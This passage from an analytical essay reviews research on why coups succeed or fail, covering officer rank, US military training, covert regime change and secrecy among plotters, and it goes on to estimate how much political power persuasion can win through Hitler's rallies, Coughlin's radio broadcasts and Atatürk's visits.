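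Those estimates suggest that the strength of governments matters more than the quality of information, but they are fragile. The shift in strength comes from a one-standard-deviation rise in coup-proofing, which in these data goes with weaker governments, perhaps because threatened rulers do more of it. The estimated effect of information depends on how many officers joined each coup, which nobody has counted, so the analysis treats conspiracies as attacks with very few participants. All 198 conspiracies failed, probably because people tend to call a plot a conspiracy when it never led to an attempt. The analysis also does not estimate the effect of a persuasive broadcast, which is different from accurate private information.

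### Why do senior insiders win so much more often?

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) records who led each of 477 military coups and coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Elite officers, who already belonged to the political leadership (such as defence ministers, service chiefs and junta members), succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for combat officers, who were outside the leadership. The odds of success were about eight times as high for elite officers as for combat officers (about 3.2 to 1 versus 0.4 to 1).

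This gap is larger than researchers have found for most structural conditions. By the rough calculation used earlier for rival armed forces, it accounts for about 22% of the variance in outcomes. In the illustrative model of skill, an outsider would need roughly four extra standard deviations of skill to offset an insider's advantage.

Singh sorted coups by rank alone and found the same pattern: the higher the leader's rank, the more likely the coup was to succeed. He counted 197 attempts led from the middle and lower ranks. Albrecht and colleagues avoided relying on rank because many armies have promoted so many officers that generals are common. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952 from outside the leadership and when, as a member of the ruling junta, he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues put the first coup in the combat group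 and the second in the elite group.

Several things could produce the gap:

- **Persuasion that comes with the post.** Singh argues that generals have the connections and authority to make a coup look like a settled matter. When a chief of staff announces that the army has taken over, people tend to believe it.
- **Force.** Sutton suggests that senior officers may simply control more of it. But majors and colonels are the ones who directly command fighting units, so if force were all that mattered they should do better than they do.
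- **Ability.** Armies promote people partly on merit. Suppose insiders were on average a full standard deviation more skilled than outsiders. In the illustrative model, that would reduce the odds ratio only from about 8 to about 5.
- **Lower stakes.** Elite coups usually replace the ruler and leave most of the ruling group in place, while combat officers threaten the whole group. Bystanders in high office have less reason to resist the first kind.
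- **Information and timing.** Insiders know more about which commanders are discontented. In the global game, a plotter who knew the government's exact strength could attack only when it was going to fall and would succeed every time, without having made it any weaker.

Timing is the hardest of these to rule out. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) takes the selection effect further, arguing that plotters' success rate reflects their own balance of risk and reward and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. This is plausible for elite officers. A defence minister has a lot to lose, and waiting for a 76% chance of success makes sense for someone who considers failure about three times as bad as success is good. The argument is less plausible for combat officers, who would have to value success about two and a half times as much as they feared failure to knowingly accept a 29% chance.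 Some no doubt did, but many of the others probably acted out of overconfidence or fear of arrest.

If insiders mostly win by waiting for good opportunities, then giving an outsider a seat in the junta would not by itself raise that person's chances on a given day from 29% to 76%, but it would give them better opportunities to wait for. For the same reason, the gap does not show how much more capable senior officers are. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes Luttwak, who doubted that any science could account for the ambitions "of a few strategically well placed individuals". The figures suggest that these individuals' position deserves at least as much attention as their ambition.

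*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025), a study of 387 coup attempts, found that attempts were significantly more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that a presidential guard made capture much less likely. Part of the link may run from success to capture, since guards who think the coup has already won have less reason to fight for the leader.

### How the theory fares in particular coups

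The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's most striking case, because the senior commanders supported it. By the battle view and the figures on rank, it should have succeeded. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, had far less force than the plotters, but his side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them. According to Orbach, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

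The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that superior force and rank are not enough. It is weaker evidence that only soldiers' beliefs about who would win mattered. Russians had elected Yeltsin two months earlier, and soldiers might have refused to attack his supporters because they thought it wrong. The plotters would have feared a refusal whatever the reason for it, so the case fits the view that soldiers back the side they prefer almost as well as Singh's view that they back the side they expect to win. It also shows that the defenders' skill can decide a coup.

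Singh's three cases of coups from the bottom of the military all involved Rawlings. The attempt in May 1979 failed, and those in June 1979 and December 1981 succeeded. Angeletos and colleagues' model is one way to understand the first two. In the model, when a government survives an attack, everyone learns that it is stronger than they might have hoped, so another attack becomes less likely until new information arrives. The mutiny that freed Rawlings provided such information, because it showed hesitant soldiers that others were willing to fight and that the government could not hold a prisoner facing execution.

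Rawlings, a flight lieutenant, took power in two of his three attempts, but he need not have been unusually talented to do so. A plotter with the usual 29% chance for combat officers on each attempt would succeed at least twice in three attempts about one time in five. By 1981 Rawlings had also led a government, so soldiers knew who he was and had seen him win. That reputation would have made a claim of victory easier to believe, though it was neither skill nor rank.

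Orbach, who has written books on the military resistance to Hitler and on the Japanese army's rebellions, accepts that Singh's theory is useful but thinks it leaves out too much. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they miss the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. Anderson has a related concern, that officers in different countries may not form the same expectations about a coup. Where bloodless coups are routine, officers know how they usually go, whereas the Chilean coup of 1973 broke with a long democratic tradition.

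The German plot of 20 July 1944 partly supports Singh. In the early afternoon, while nobody was sure whether Hitler had survived the bomb, the conspirators' assurances that the whole army was with them swayed many officers. Then Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even people who had supported the plot began to desert it. The conspirators had not taken the radio stations, which was a failure of execution.

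Orbach doubts that better execution would have been enough. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow their generals against Hitler while he was alive, however badly the war was going, so the claim that the army had changed sides did not sound credible. If the conspirators had held the radio stations, they might have kept him cut off for long enough, but Orbach thinks this would have been extremely difficult. Loyalty to Hitler deterred officers from taking part, and each officer knew that it deterred the others. Ideology can therefore affect the outcome even through officers who do not share it, because they have to predict how those who do will behave.

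In Tokyo in February 1936, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers in killing political and military leaders and occupying much of the city centre. But they became almost paralysed when they met senior officers. Even so, the army's leadership was divided on the first day, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win and considered joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rising and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. Orbach considers this the decisive moment, because the rebels also regarded the emperor's authority as divine. Suppressing them took three more days only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

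Orbach concludes from this that ideology matters and that civilians can decide a coup, since the emperor and his courtiers were not soldiers. Singh allows for civilians with strong influence over officers, and the emperor had as much as anyone could. His order was also a nearly perfect public signal, because every officer knew that every other officer would feel bound by it. But it had that effect only because of what Japanese officers already believed, and a group of captains could not have gained comparable influence through planning.

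A few committed officers can also defeat plotters who manage their message well. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the flow of information and created enough confusion to deter senior officers from opposing them. Singh regards this as support for his theory. The Strategy Bridge replies that the coup ended when loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. The same review asks whether messaging depends on a regime's legitimacy, since soldiers more readily believe that a government has fallen if they already think it deserves to. It suggests that popularity may explain why several early coup attempts against Rawlings failed, which Singh does not examine.

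The coordination theory is hard to test in cases like these, because after a coup has failed, it is always possible to say that officers must have expected it to fail. Singh blames a garbled message for the Venezuelan officer Hugo Chávez's failure to take power in 1992 despite wide support. That may be right, but a firm test would need evidence of what officers expected before they knew the result, and such evidence is rare.

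The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 is the most serious challenge to Singh's emphasis on broadcasting. The plotters seized the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*, and announced that they were in control. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan remained free and addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach argues that in a modern country, with its many channels and social media, no group can make its victory seem certain by seizing a television station. He expects both sides to keep addressing the public and compete to be believed, which makes a coup more like an election campaign than Singh allows.

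Turkey also counts against Singh's view that civilians and street protests rarely matter. In the data behind *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, coups with broad popular participation succeeded in 71 of 82 cases, compared with 305 of 559 for those that were neither popular nor conspiratorial. Crowds may have helped those coups succeed, or they may have come out once the coups were clearly winning. In Turkey they came out against the plotters while the result was still in doubt, and soldiers who had expected a quick takeover had to decide whether to fire on them.

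## Do training, secrecy and discipline raise plotters' chances?

No dataset scores coup plotters for ability. The nearest substitute is training, because the United States records how many foreign officers it teaches and where they come from. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) uses these records for 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. It focuses on International Military Education and Training (IMET), a US programme that pays for foreign officers to take courses lasting from a few weeks to a year. The curriculum includes human rights and civilian control of the army, but military-backed coup attempts occurred in 5.3% of country-years that followed training and in 2.7% of those that did not.

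Savage and Caverley expected training to help plotters. Many coups are so badly run that the side with the fewest blunders wins, so a small gain in competence might help a lot. They also argue that training differs from other aid because a ruler who receives money or weapons can shift his own budget towards a rival guard, but he cannot transfer what his officers have learned. Their results fit this argument. After controlling for wealth, past coups, military spending and other conditions, they found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of officers trained roughly doubled the chance of an attempt. Other US military aid had no clear effect, and training had no link to coups without military backing.

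### More attempts or better ones?

More attempts could mean that trained officers are better at coups, or only that more of them want one. Knowing what share of attempts succeeded helps distinguish these explanations. The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem* gives the number of attempts in each group and reports that 72 of the 165 attempts after training succeeded.

According to The Journalist's Resource, about 61% of all the attempts failed, and two thirds of the successful ones followed training. That implies about 107 successes, of which about 35 came without training.

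| | Training in the previous year | No training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country-years | 3,274 | 4,101 |
| Attempts | 165 | 110 |
| Successful coups | 72 | about 35 |
| Success rate per attempt | 44% | about 32% |
| Successful coups per 100 country-years | 2.2 | about 0.9 |

(These counts put the rate of attempts after training at 5.0%, slightly below the published 5.3%.)

Successful coups were about 2.6 times as common after training. Attempts were 1.9 times as common and 1.4 times as likely to succeed, so most of the difference came from extra attempts. Savage and Caverley's own model gives a similar estimate, in which more spending on training raises the yearly chance of a successful coup by about 0.8 percentage points, to around 2.5 times what it would otherwise be.

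The gap between 32% and 44% is about what one standard deviation of skill adds in the illustrative model. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, and the 32% comes from rounded figures. The data also show only whether a country's officers received training in the previous year, not whether those officers took part in the coup. The Nation and The Journalist's Resource both attribute the successful coups to the trainees, which these counts cannot establish.

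Because of the selection effect, a real gain in ability could lead mostly to more attempts, as seen here, but so could a stronger motive or less fear of punishment. Savage and Caverley note that governments are reluctant to lose officers who are hard to replace. After a failed coup in Thailand in 1981, 52 members of a faction led by US-trained officers spent five weeks in detention, took part in an apology ceremony and rejoined the army. Officers who expect such leniency can risk a coup at worse odds, which would lower their success rate and hide some of the benefit of skill.

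### Is training the cause?

A 2010 study by Ruby and Gibler, quoted in *Pitfalls of Professionalism?* by Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster, concluded the opposite, that US training "encourages political stability" by teaching foreign officers to accept civilian authority. Savage and Caverley reply that Ruby and Gibler counted only students in the two most senior grades of war college, whereas many coup leaders come from lower ranks. Most of those students also had their courses paid for by their own governments, so they were not receiving aid.

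A later reanalysis, *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel, 2022), casts more doubt on the idea that skill explains the result. It covers a much wider range of US programmes and found the link with coups in only one of them. Ratner's *Coup Contagions* identifies that programme as IMET, out of 34 that taught more than 2.3 million people between 1999 and 2016. The link is absent even for the US regional security centres, which teach the same class of senior officer. If military competence explained the link, other programmes that teach it should also raise the risk. But 17 years contain far fewer coups than the four decades that Savage and Caverley studied, so the reanalysis could have missed a modest effect.

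The dissertation *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups* finds no link to coups even for IMET, a US training program, between 1991 and 2012, and warns against pooling Cold War data with later data. Savage and Caverley had reported in *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017) that the link holds both during and after the Cold War. The dissertation also examines Jordan, which had gone half a century without a military coup attempt despite receiving enormous amounts of training and having many of the usual risk factors. It credits this to the royal court's skill in managing competing interests.

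The courses may also attract officers who were already able or well connected. Savage and Caverley answer that the United States sets a quota for each country, so an army with more talented officers does not receive more places. This addresses differences between countries, but not which officers within a country get the places. Jahara Matisek, a US officer who has interviewed hundreds of African military personnel, writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *To Coup or Not to Coup* that US courses are the most coveted. Some officers win a place on merit and others through the regime's patronage. A trained officer may therefore have been more skilled or better placed before leaving home.

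### Skill, prestige or contacts

Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's coup of March 2012, had studied English in Texas, intelligence in Arizona and infantry tactics in Georgia. The tactical training may have helped him least. Back home he taught English, which made him well known and popular among ordinary soldiers, and that popularity helped him take charge of a mutiny on his base. He also wore a US Marine Corps pin. The anthropologist Bruce Whitehouse, whom Savage and Caverley quote, argues that the pin suggested special preparation and access to powerful outsiders. In the coordination game, such prestige could help a junior officer look likely to win, even if it didn't improve his planning.

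Contacts may matter as well. Guineans called their country's 2008 coup "the German coup" because its organisers, junior officers who had trained in Germany, could talk discreetly in German. Böhmelt and colleagues found that countries with military academies had more coup attempts between 1950 and 2004, mainly under non-democratic governments. They argue that academies give officers a shared outlook and a network of people they trust. Academies also teach military skills, so the finding doesn't show how much contacts alone matter. But trust is most valuable where a careless conversation can lead to prison, which would help explain why the effect is concentrated in dictatorships.

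Skill might even discourage coups. Quinlivan argued in his work on coup-proofing that technical education makes officers more aware of what can go wrong and more dependent on detailed plans and coordination, which give the security services more to discover.

Of these cases, the attempted coup in the Gambia in December 2014 comes closest to one in which the plotters had a plan but no official position. Lamin Sanneh, a lieutenant colonel, had earned a master's degree at the US National Defense University and then commanded President Yahya Jammeh's personal security force. After losing his place in the army, he fled to the United States and recruited a small group of Gambian exiles. He wrote a six-page strategy full of Pentagon terms such as "critical vulnerabilities" and "centers of gravity". The attempt failed. US officials had received intelligence about it and took steps to let Senegal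 intercept plotters on their way.

Four junior officers started the 1994 coup that brought Jammeh to power. Three of them had attended officer training in the United States, so both groups had American training, but the 1994 plotters were still serving in the army they needed to win over. The comparison is at best suggestive, because Jammeh had had twenty years to prepare for a challenge, and Sanneh's fluency in strategic jargon does not prove that his plan was good.

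In Benin, the plotters had military skill and a position inside the army. On 7 December 2025, members of the Special Forces Group, the country's leading counterterrorism unit, seized national television, tried to detain President Patrice Talon and took senior officers hostage. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026), in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, think the plotters were exploiting a temporary absence of top commanders. But they failed to capture Talon, and loyal troops, Nigerian airstrikes and a rapid intervention by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ended the coup within hours. With better execution, the plotters might have captured Talon, but it is less clear how they could have countered the Nigerian airstrikes.

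Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes argue that elite units threaten civilian rule, citing successful coups in Guinea in 2021 and Niger in 2023. They chose these countries because coups had happened there. In *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, Seymour and McLauchlin (2020) note that trained elite troops may instead help protect a ruler, as in Chad. They call for more study of cases where training is not followed by a coup.

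### Expert planners from outside

US operations during the Cold War are a different test because the planners were well-funded professionals trying to overthrow governments they did not belong to. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) identifies 64 covert US attempts between 1947 and 1989 to replace a foreign country's leaders or type of regime. She says in an interview on Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she required at least three primary government documents for each case. She counts 25 of the attempts (39%) as successes because they replaced the target government and brought US-backed forces to power.

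| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Backing a military coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Backing armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The attempts add up to more than 64 because an operation could use several methods. The elections are not seizures of power, and in many of them the US-backed party was already ahead in the polls. Without the elections, the success rate falls to about a quarter.

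The same government planned all these operations, so its expertise doesn't easily explain why 69% of the coups succeeded but only 11% of the operations backing armed dissidents did. The coup plotters it backed usually already held power inside the state, while the armed dissidents were generally weak compared with the governments they fought. The coups did better than the roughly 50% typical of coup attempts, which could reflect American help. But with only 13 cases, plotters with even odds would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

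The success of covert operations also varied with the target. O'Rourke gives rates of about 10% against Soviet allies, 43% against non-aligned countries and 70% against American allies. She concludes that the operations were most likely to succeed where they required the least effort from Washington.

These planners were also less selective than most coup plotters, because failure did them little harm. If failure is only a tenth as bad as success is good, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 9%. A colonel who would be executed for failing needs much better odds. American willingness to back unlikely attempts therefore helps to explain the low success rate. It also makes the record more informative about skill, because the record shows that expert help seldom made an unlikely attempt succeed.

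The planners were not always wise, however. O'Rourke says that the CIA or the president commissioned several reviews of covert action, which repeatedly concluded that it was not worthwhile. She adds that CIA officers who knew the target country were often more hesitant than the White House. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), Grauer finds the continued use of covert action despite these reviews hard to reconcile with O'Rourke's picture of governments weighing risks rationally. A more capable planner might have raised the success rate mainly by refusing bad operations, without overthrowing any more governments.

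More expertise can also bring problems. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis on 66 covert operations, finds that success was highest when a moderate number of government agencies were involved. It argues that extra agencies contribute expertise at first, but that the work of coordinating them eventually outweighs the benefit. Difficult targets may also have drawn in more agencies, which could partly explain why operations with many agencies succeeded less often.

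O'Rourke describes a similar conflict between size and secrecy. Overthrowing a strong government takes a large operation, and large operations are hard to hide. In more than 70% of the covert cases, someone at the time publicly accused the United States of interfering. About two thirds of the six operations it conducted openly succeeded, though six cases are too few to show much.

### How much is discipline worth?

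Discipline includes carrying out orders under pressure, but its clearest benefit before a coup is secrecy. Suppose a plot has *n* members and each has the same probability *b* of betraying it before it begins, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is:

(1 − *b*)^*n*

| Number of plotters | 5% chance each of betrayal | 1% chance each of betrayal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
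| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

For a group of 20, cutting each person's chance of betraying the plot from 5% to 1% more than doubles the chance of reaching the day of the coup. If the coup then has a 50% chance of success, the plotters' overall chance rises from 18% to 41%. Perfect secrecy would raise it only to 50%, unless greater surprise also made the coup itself more likely to succeed. Coup datasets don't capture most of this gain, because many betrayed plots are never recorded as attempts.

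Real betrayals are not independent, because one arrest can lead to others and every member has a reason to inform once the plot looks doomed. Plots also differ in how well their leaders choose people. Suppose half of all 20-person plots contain only reliable members, while in the other half each member has a 10% chance of betraying the plot. The average chance is still 5%, but 56% of plots stay secret, compared with 36% when every member has the same 5% chance. About 90% of the plots that stay secret come from the reliable half, so judging whom to trust could matter more than any later precaution.

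The physicist David Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) uses a similar model to estimate how long large conspiracies could last. Grimes estimated leak rates from three exposed scandals, including the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. His lowest estimate was about four leaks a year for every million people in on the secret. At that rate, a secret shared by 2,500 people has about a 5% chance of leaking within five years, and a plot of 20 people has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking within a year.

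That rate is far too low for a coup, because an officer who reports a plot may save his own life and earn a promotion, while a government employee who exposes a scandal may lose a career. Grimes also had to guess how many people knew each secret, and his examples leave out conspiracies that nobody has exposed. Critics also found that his original formula allowed the probability that a secret had already leaked to fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. Estimates for a group of constant size avoid this error but still depend on the uncertain leak rate.

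Plotters can also improve secrecy by using fewer people. In the table, reducing a group from 20 to 5 raises the chance of secrecy from 36% to 77%, nearly as much as cutting each member's chance of betrayal to 1%. But on the day of the attempt, a smaller group has fewer committed supporters and must win over more of the army after revealing itself. Opponents can also discover a plot without a traitor's help. O'Rourke found that some Soviet allies had infiltrated American operations and kept quiet to learn more, which left the planners believing their secret was safe.

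## How much power can persuasion win?

Hitler first tried to take power by force, leading a coup attempt in Munich in November 1923 known as the Beer Hall Putsch. It failed, and in prison he decided that his party would have to win votes instead. He told a Nazi fundraiser that outvoting the other parties might take longer than shooting them, but that their own constitution would then guarantee the result. Winning votes depends much less on secrecy than a coup does, and much more on persuasion. Few politicians have had a greater reputation as a speaker than Hitler, so if persuasion can win power, his campaigns are among the most likely places to see it.

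### Hitler's speeches

In March 1925, Bavaria took Hitler's speaking seriously enough to ban him from addressing public meetings, and many other German states did the same. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years, Hitler made 455 public appearances. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) estimates that they drew at least 4.5 million people in total. His party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

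Hitler's campaign chose where he spoke, so simply comparing the places he visited with the places he didn't can't show whether his speeches caused the rise. He tended to speak in populous areas and, once he began travelling by plane in April 1932, near airfields. Selb and Munzert used such features to estimate each county's chance of a visit, then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had nearly the same chance. They dropped visited counties that had no close match. They counted a county as visited if its main town lay within 10 kilometres of a rally, and left out counties slightly further away because voters there might have travelled to hear him.

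The last step is a difference-in-differences comparison. It takes the change in the Nazi vote in the visited counties from one election to the next and subtracts the change in their unvisited partners. Anything that moved both groups equally, such as rising unemployment across the country, drops out. These are the estimates that Selb and Munzert report for the paired counties, in percentage points of all eligible voters:

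| Election | Change in unvisited counties | Change in visited counties | Difference (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1930 | +12.7 | +13.1 | +0.4 (1.2) |
| Presidential run-off, April 1932 | +4.0 | +5.2 | +1.2 (0.5) |
| July 1932 | +19.3 | +17.0 | −2.3 (0.9) |
| November 1932 | −4.9 | −4.7 | +0.2 (0.4) |
| March 1933 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +0.5 (0.7) |

In September 1930 the Nazi vote rose by about 13 percentage points both in places Hitler visited and in places he didn't. The estimate of his visits' effect in that election is too imprecise to reliably detect a gain of two points, but even that gain would be a small part of the rise.

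The 1932 presidential run-off is the only election in which Hitler's rallies brought him a clear gain, and its campaign was unusual. President Paul von Hindenburg, the front-runner, cut the campaign to six days by emergency decree and made no public appearances. Hitler flew to 21 rallies, as many as five in a day. The Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results* puts his gain near the rallies at one to two percentage points. The counties he visited had roughly 3.9 million eligible voters, so a gain of 1.2 points would be a little under 50,000 votes. His national total rose by more than two million votes between the two rounds, but he lost the election.

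The negative figure for July 1932 is odd, because the Nazis made their largest gain at that election. A flaw in the comparison seems more likely than Hitler putting voters off. He spoke mostly in towns and cities, where the party was growing more slowly, and the pairing may not have removed all of that difference. Without any pairing, the estimate is even lower, at −3.8 points. Such a flaw could also obscure small benefits at the other elections.

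Selb and Munzert call the results inconclusive when only the rallies held shortly before each election are counted. For March 1933, rallies in the last twelve weeks are associated with a gain of about two points, but Hitler was already chancellor. The July 1932 estimates stay negative however short the period.

Some of the rallies' effect may have come from intimidation rather than persuasion. In 1930 turnout rose by 2.4 points less in the visited counties than in the counties paired with them. The Communists, the Nazis' main enemies on the street, seem to have lost about 0.8 points in the visited counties, a third of that shortfall. Historians have documented Nazi violence around campaign events, which could have kept opponents from voting.

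### What the comparison could miss

A speech can persuade much of its audience and barely change a county's result. If 10,000 of a county's 100,000 voters attend a rally and the speaker wins over a tenth of them, the result moves by one point. It moves by less if most of the crowd already supported the party.

The comparison would also miss a nationwide effect, because if Hitler's fame as a speaker raised the Nazi vote equally everywhere, visited and unvisited counties would show the same rise. Selb and Munzert doubt that news of the rallies spread so far, since the Nazis had little access to radio, their national newspaper sold few copies and most of the public media were hostile. In 1930 the estimated gain also shrank with distance from the rally, as expected of a local effect. By July 1932, though, 86% of counties lay within 50 kilometres of a place where Hitler had spoken since the previous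 election, so if news of the rallies travelled that far, few unaffected counties remained for comparison.

Selb and Munzert point out that the speeches may have helped the party in ways other than winning votes, such as by raising money, recruiting members or making the party look energetic. They found that local branches grew no faster in visited counties over the following parliamentary term, but their samples were too small to detect a brief jump in membership after a rally. The study also does not cover private persuasion. It excludes 111 non-public appearances, most of them speeches to party officials.

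The study shows that one more visit from Hitler moved few votes nearby, but it doesn't show how the Nazis would have done under a dull leader. Selb and Munzert put more weight on mass unemployment, weak support for democracy and voters' detachment from the established parties. They may well be right, but they rely on other people's research for this, because their own design removes the effect of national conditions and so can't compare it with the effect of the speeches.

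### The speaker or the channel?

Radio had a larger and more changeable effect on the Nazi vote. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) estimated which areas could receive broadcasts by modelling how signals weaken over distance and terrain. Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio while the Weimar government controlled political news. This effect reversed in the campaign for the election of 5 March 1933, after Hitler became chancellor at the end of January and the stations began to broadcast pro-Nazi material.

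Hitler cannot have become a much better speaker in five weeks, but his appointment as chancellor gave him control of the radio transmitters. Adena and colleagues therefore give good evidence that control of radio mattered. They don't show that Hitler's skill was irrelevant, since a duller chancellor might have gained less from the same airtime.

The strongest evidence of an individual's power to persuade comes from the United States. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, had about 30 million weekly radio listeners in the 1930s and turned against President Franklin Roosevelt. Hills and valleys made his signal stronger in some counties than in otherwise similar ones. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) used this variation to estimate his influence on the 1936 presidential election. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the broadcasts lowered Roosevelt's vote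 share by about two percentage points. The effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin went off the air.

On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang expresses the result as a persuasion rate of about 28%. A persuasion rate is the share of an audience that changes its behaviour, not counting people who would have behaved that way already. News media usually have rates of 6% to 20%, and Fox News's rate was 11% in an earlier study.

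A high persuasion rate can produce only a small change in an election. Suppose 60% of voters would have backed Roosevelt, and a stronger radio signal lets Coughlin reach an extra 12% of the electorate. If he converts 28% of the Roosevelt supporters he newly reaches, Roosevelt loses 0.12 × 0.60 × 0.28, or about two percentage points. Roosevelt won in a landslide, and William Lemke, the candidate Coughlin supported, got about 2% of the vote.

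Wang compares places with good and poor reception of Coughlin's broadcasts, not Coughlin with another broadcaster, so the comparison can't show how much of his persuasion rate came from unusual ability. Listeners in the 1930s had few alternatives, and many had lost their jobs or savings. As a priest, Coughlin also had authority with Catholics before he spoke, which may be why they responded most. By the definitions used here, some of these advantages count as position.

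A study of Turkey comes closer to comparing one speaker with another. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the country's first president, visited about a quarter of its cities between 1923 and 1938 to promote his nation-building programme. In *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building*, Assouad (2021) measured his influence by the names parents gave their babies. His government was replacing Arabic and Persian words with "Pure Turkish" ones, so a Pure Turkish first name suggests that the new national identity had reached a family. Assouad compared how names changed after his visits with how they changed in districts he did not visit. She also repeated the comparison using only places he passed through on the way to somewhere else, since nobody had selected them for their politics.

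A visit raised the share of newborns with such names by 0.45 percentage points, a 7% increase over the earlier level. The effect grew to almost 1.5 points after fifteen years and disappeared after about twenty-five. A speech alone probably wouldn't produce such slow growth. Assouad found that visits often led Atatürk's party to open a local branch, and she credits these branches with much of the later spread.

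In the 2020 version of the study, Assouad reported that Atatürk's visits had more effect than those of his prime minister, İsmet İnönü, and took this as a sign of something particular to Atatürk. The comparison is useful because both men represented the same government and promoted the same language. But Atatürk was also the head of state and a national hero, so his advantage could have come from office and reputation as much as from any gift for persuasion. Parents in an authoritarian state may also have chosen a name out of caution or ambition. And Atatürk already held power, so the study measures how a ruler spreads his ideas, not how a challenger takes office.

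### Ordinary campaigns

Researchers can test ordinary political persuasion with field experiments, in which a campaign visits or writes to some voters chosen at random and leaves others alone. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments from the United States and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections is zero.

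These experiments have a stronger design than any of the historical studies because they assign the message at random, but they measure only what one more contact adds. By the time a canvasser knocks, an American voter usually knows each candidate's party and has heard from both sides. The campaigns are also mostly about equally competent, a form of range restriction, so the experiments don't show what a far better persuader could do with the same voters. Hitler's campaigns are informative partly because they were much larger than his rivals', and most of the estimated effects of his visits were still close to zero.

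Kalla and Broockman did find one way to improve the results. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in a campaign to learn which groups of voters would change their minds, and then concentrated on those groups. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters from polls, experience and intuition would have, without the canvassers needing to become more eloquent.

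### Persuading the few who control force or appointments

Winning voters is only one way persuasion can bring power, and often not the decisive one. The Nazi vote fell in November 1932, yet Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor less than three months later. Coup plotters usually need the support of a brigade commander, a chief of staff or a few members of a junta, not of voters.

Persuasion could be far more powerful when the audience is small, because a persuader can reach everyone who matters. Suppose a council of five decides by majority whether to support a bid for power. If each member independently has a 40% chance of voting for it, the bid has a 32% chance of passing. If someone spoke to all five and persuaded them at Coughlin's rate of 28%, each member's chance of voting for it would rise to 57%, and the bid's chance of passing would nearly double to 63%. The same persuasion rate lowered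 Roosevelt's vote by only about two points.

No one knows whether a similar rate applies to generals and ministers. They have more at stake than voters. They usually know the person talking to them and what that person wants, and they can ask a rival for the other side. If Singh is right about coups, many officers care less about the merits of a cause than about whether it will win, so a brilliant argument for the cause might not persuade them.

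Systematic evidence on persuading such people is very thin. Nobody can assign coup plotters at random to lobby generals, the conversations are private, and those who took part have reasons to misremember them. In a rare measurement that bears on the question, Assouad found that the effect of Atatürk's visits was stronger where he met local elites and weak where he met only crowds. She concludes that he spread the new identity mainly by winning over or co-opting an educated minority. Her evidence is suggestive at best, since he may have met the elites who already agreed with him. The two versions of her study also differ. In the 2021 version, effects were stronger in places that had once had a nationalist club, but in the 2020 version such places did not account for the result. The local notables he met were also dealing with a sitting president who could help or ruin them.

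Hitler's attempt to win over powerful men in 1923 shows that an audience can matter more than a speaker. On the night of the putsch, he seized a Munich beer hall where Bavaria's three most powerful officials were at a meeting: the head of its emergency government, the army commander and the chief of the state police. He took them into a side room at gunpoint and asked them to join him, but they held back. He returned to the hall and won over a hostile crowd with a short speech. With the crowd cheering and the war hero Erich Ludendorff at Hitler's side, the three men publicly promised their support. Once free to leave, they broke the promise, and the next day the state police fired on Hitler's march and ended the coup.

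## Do revolutions depend on their leaders?

The police who fired on Hitler's march in 1923 still obeyed their commanders. Many theorists of revolution think that this kind of obedience decides the outcome and that revolutionaries can do little until it breaks down.

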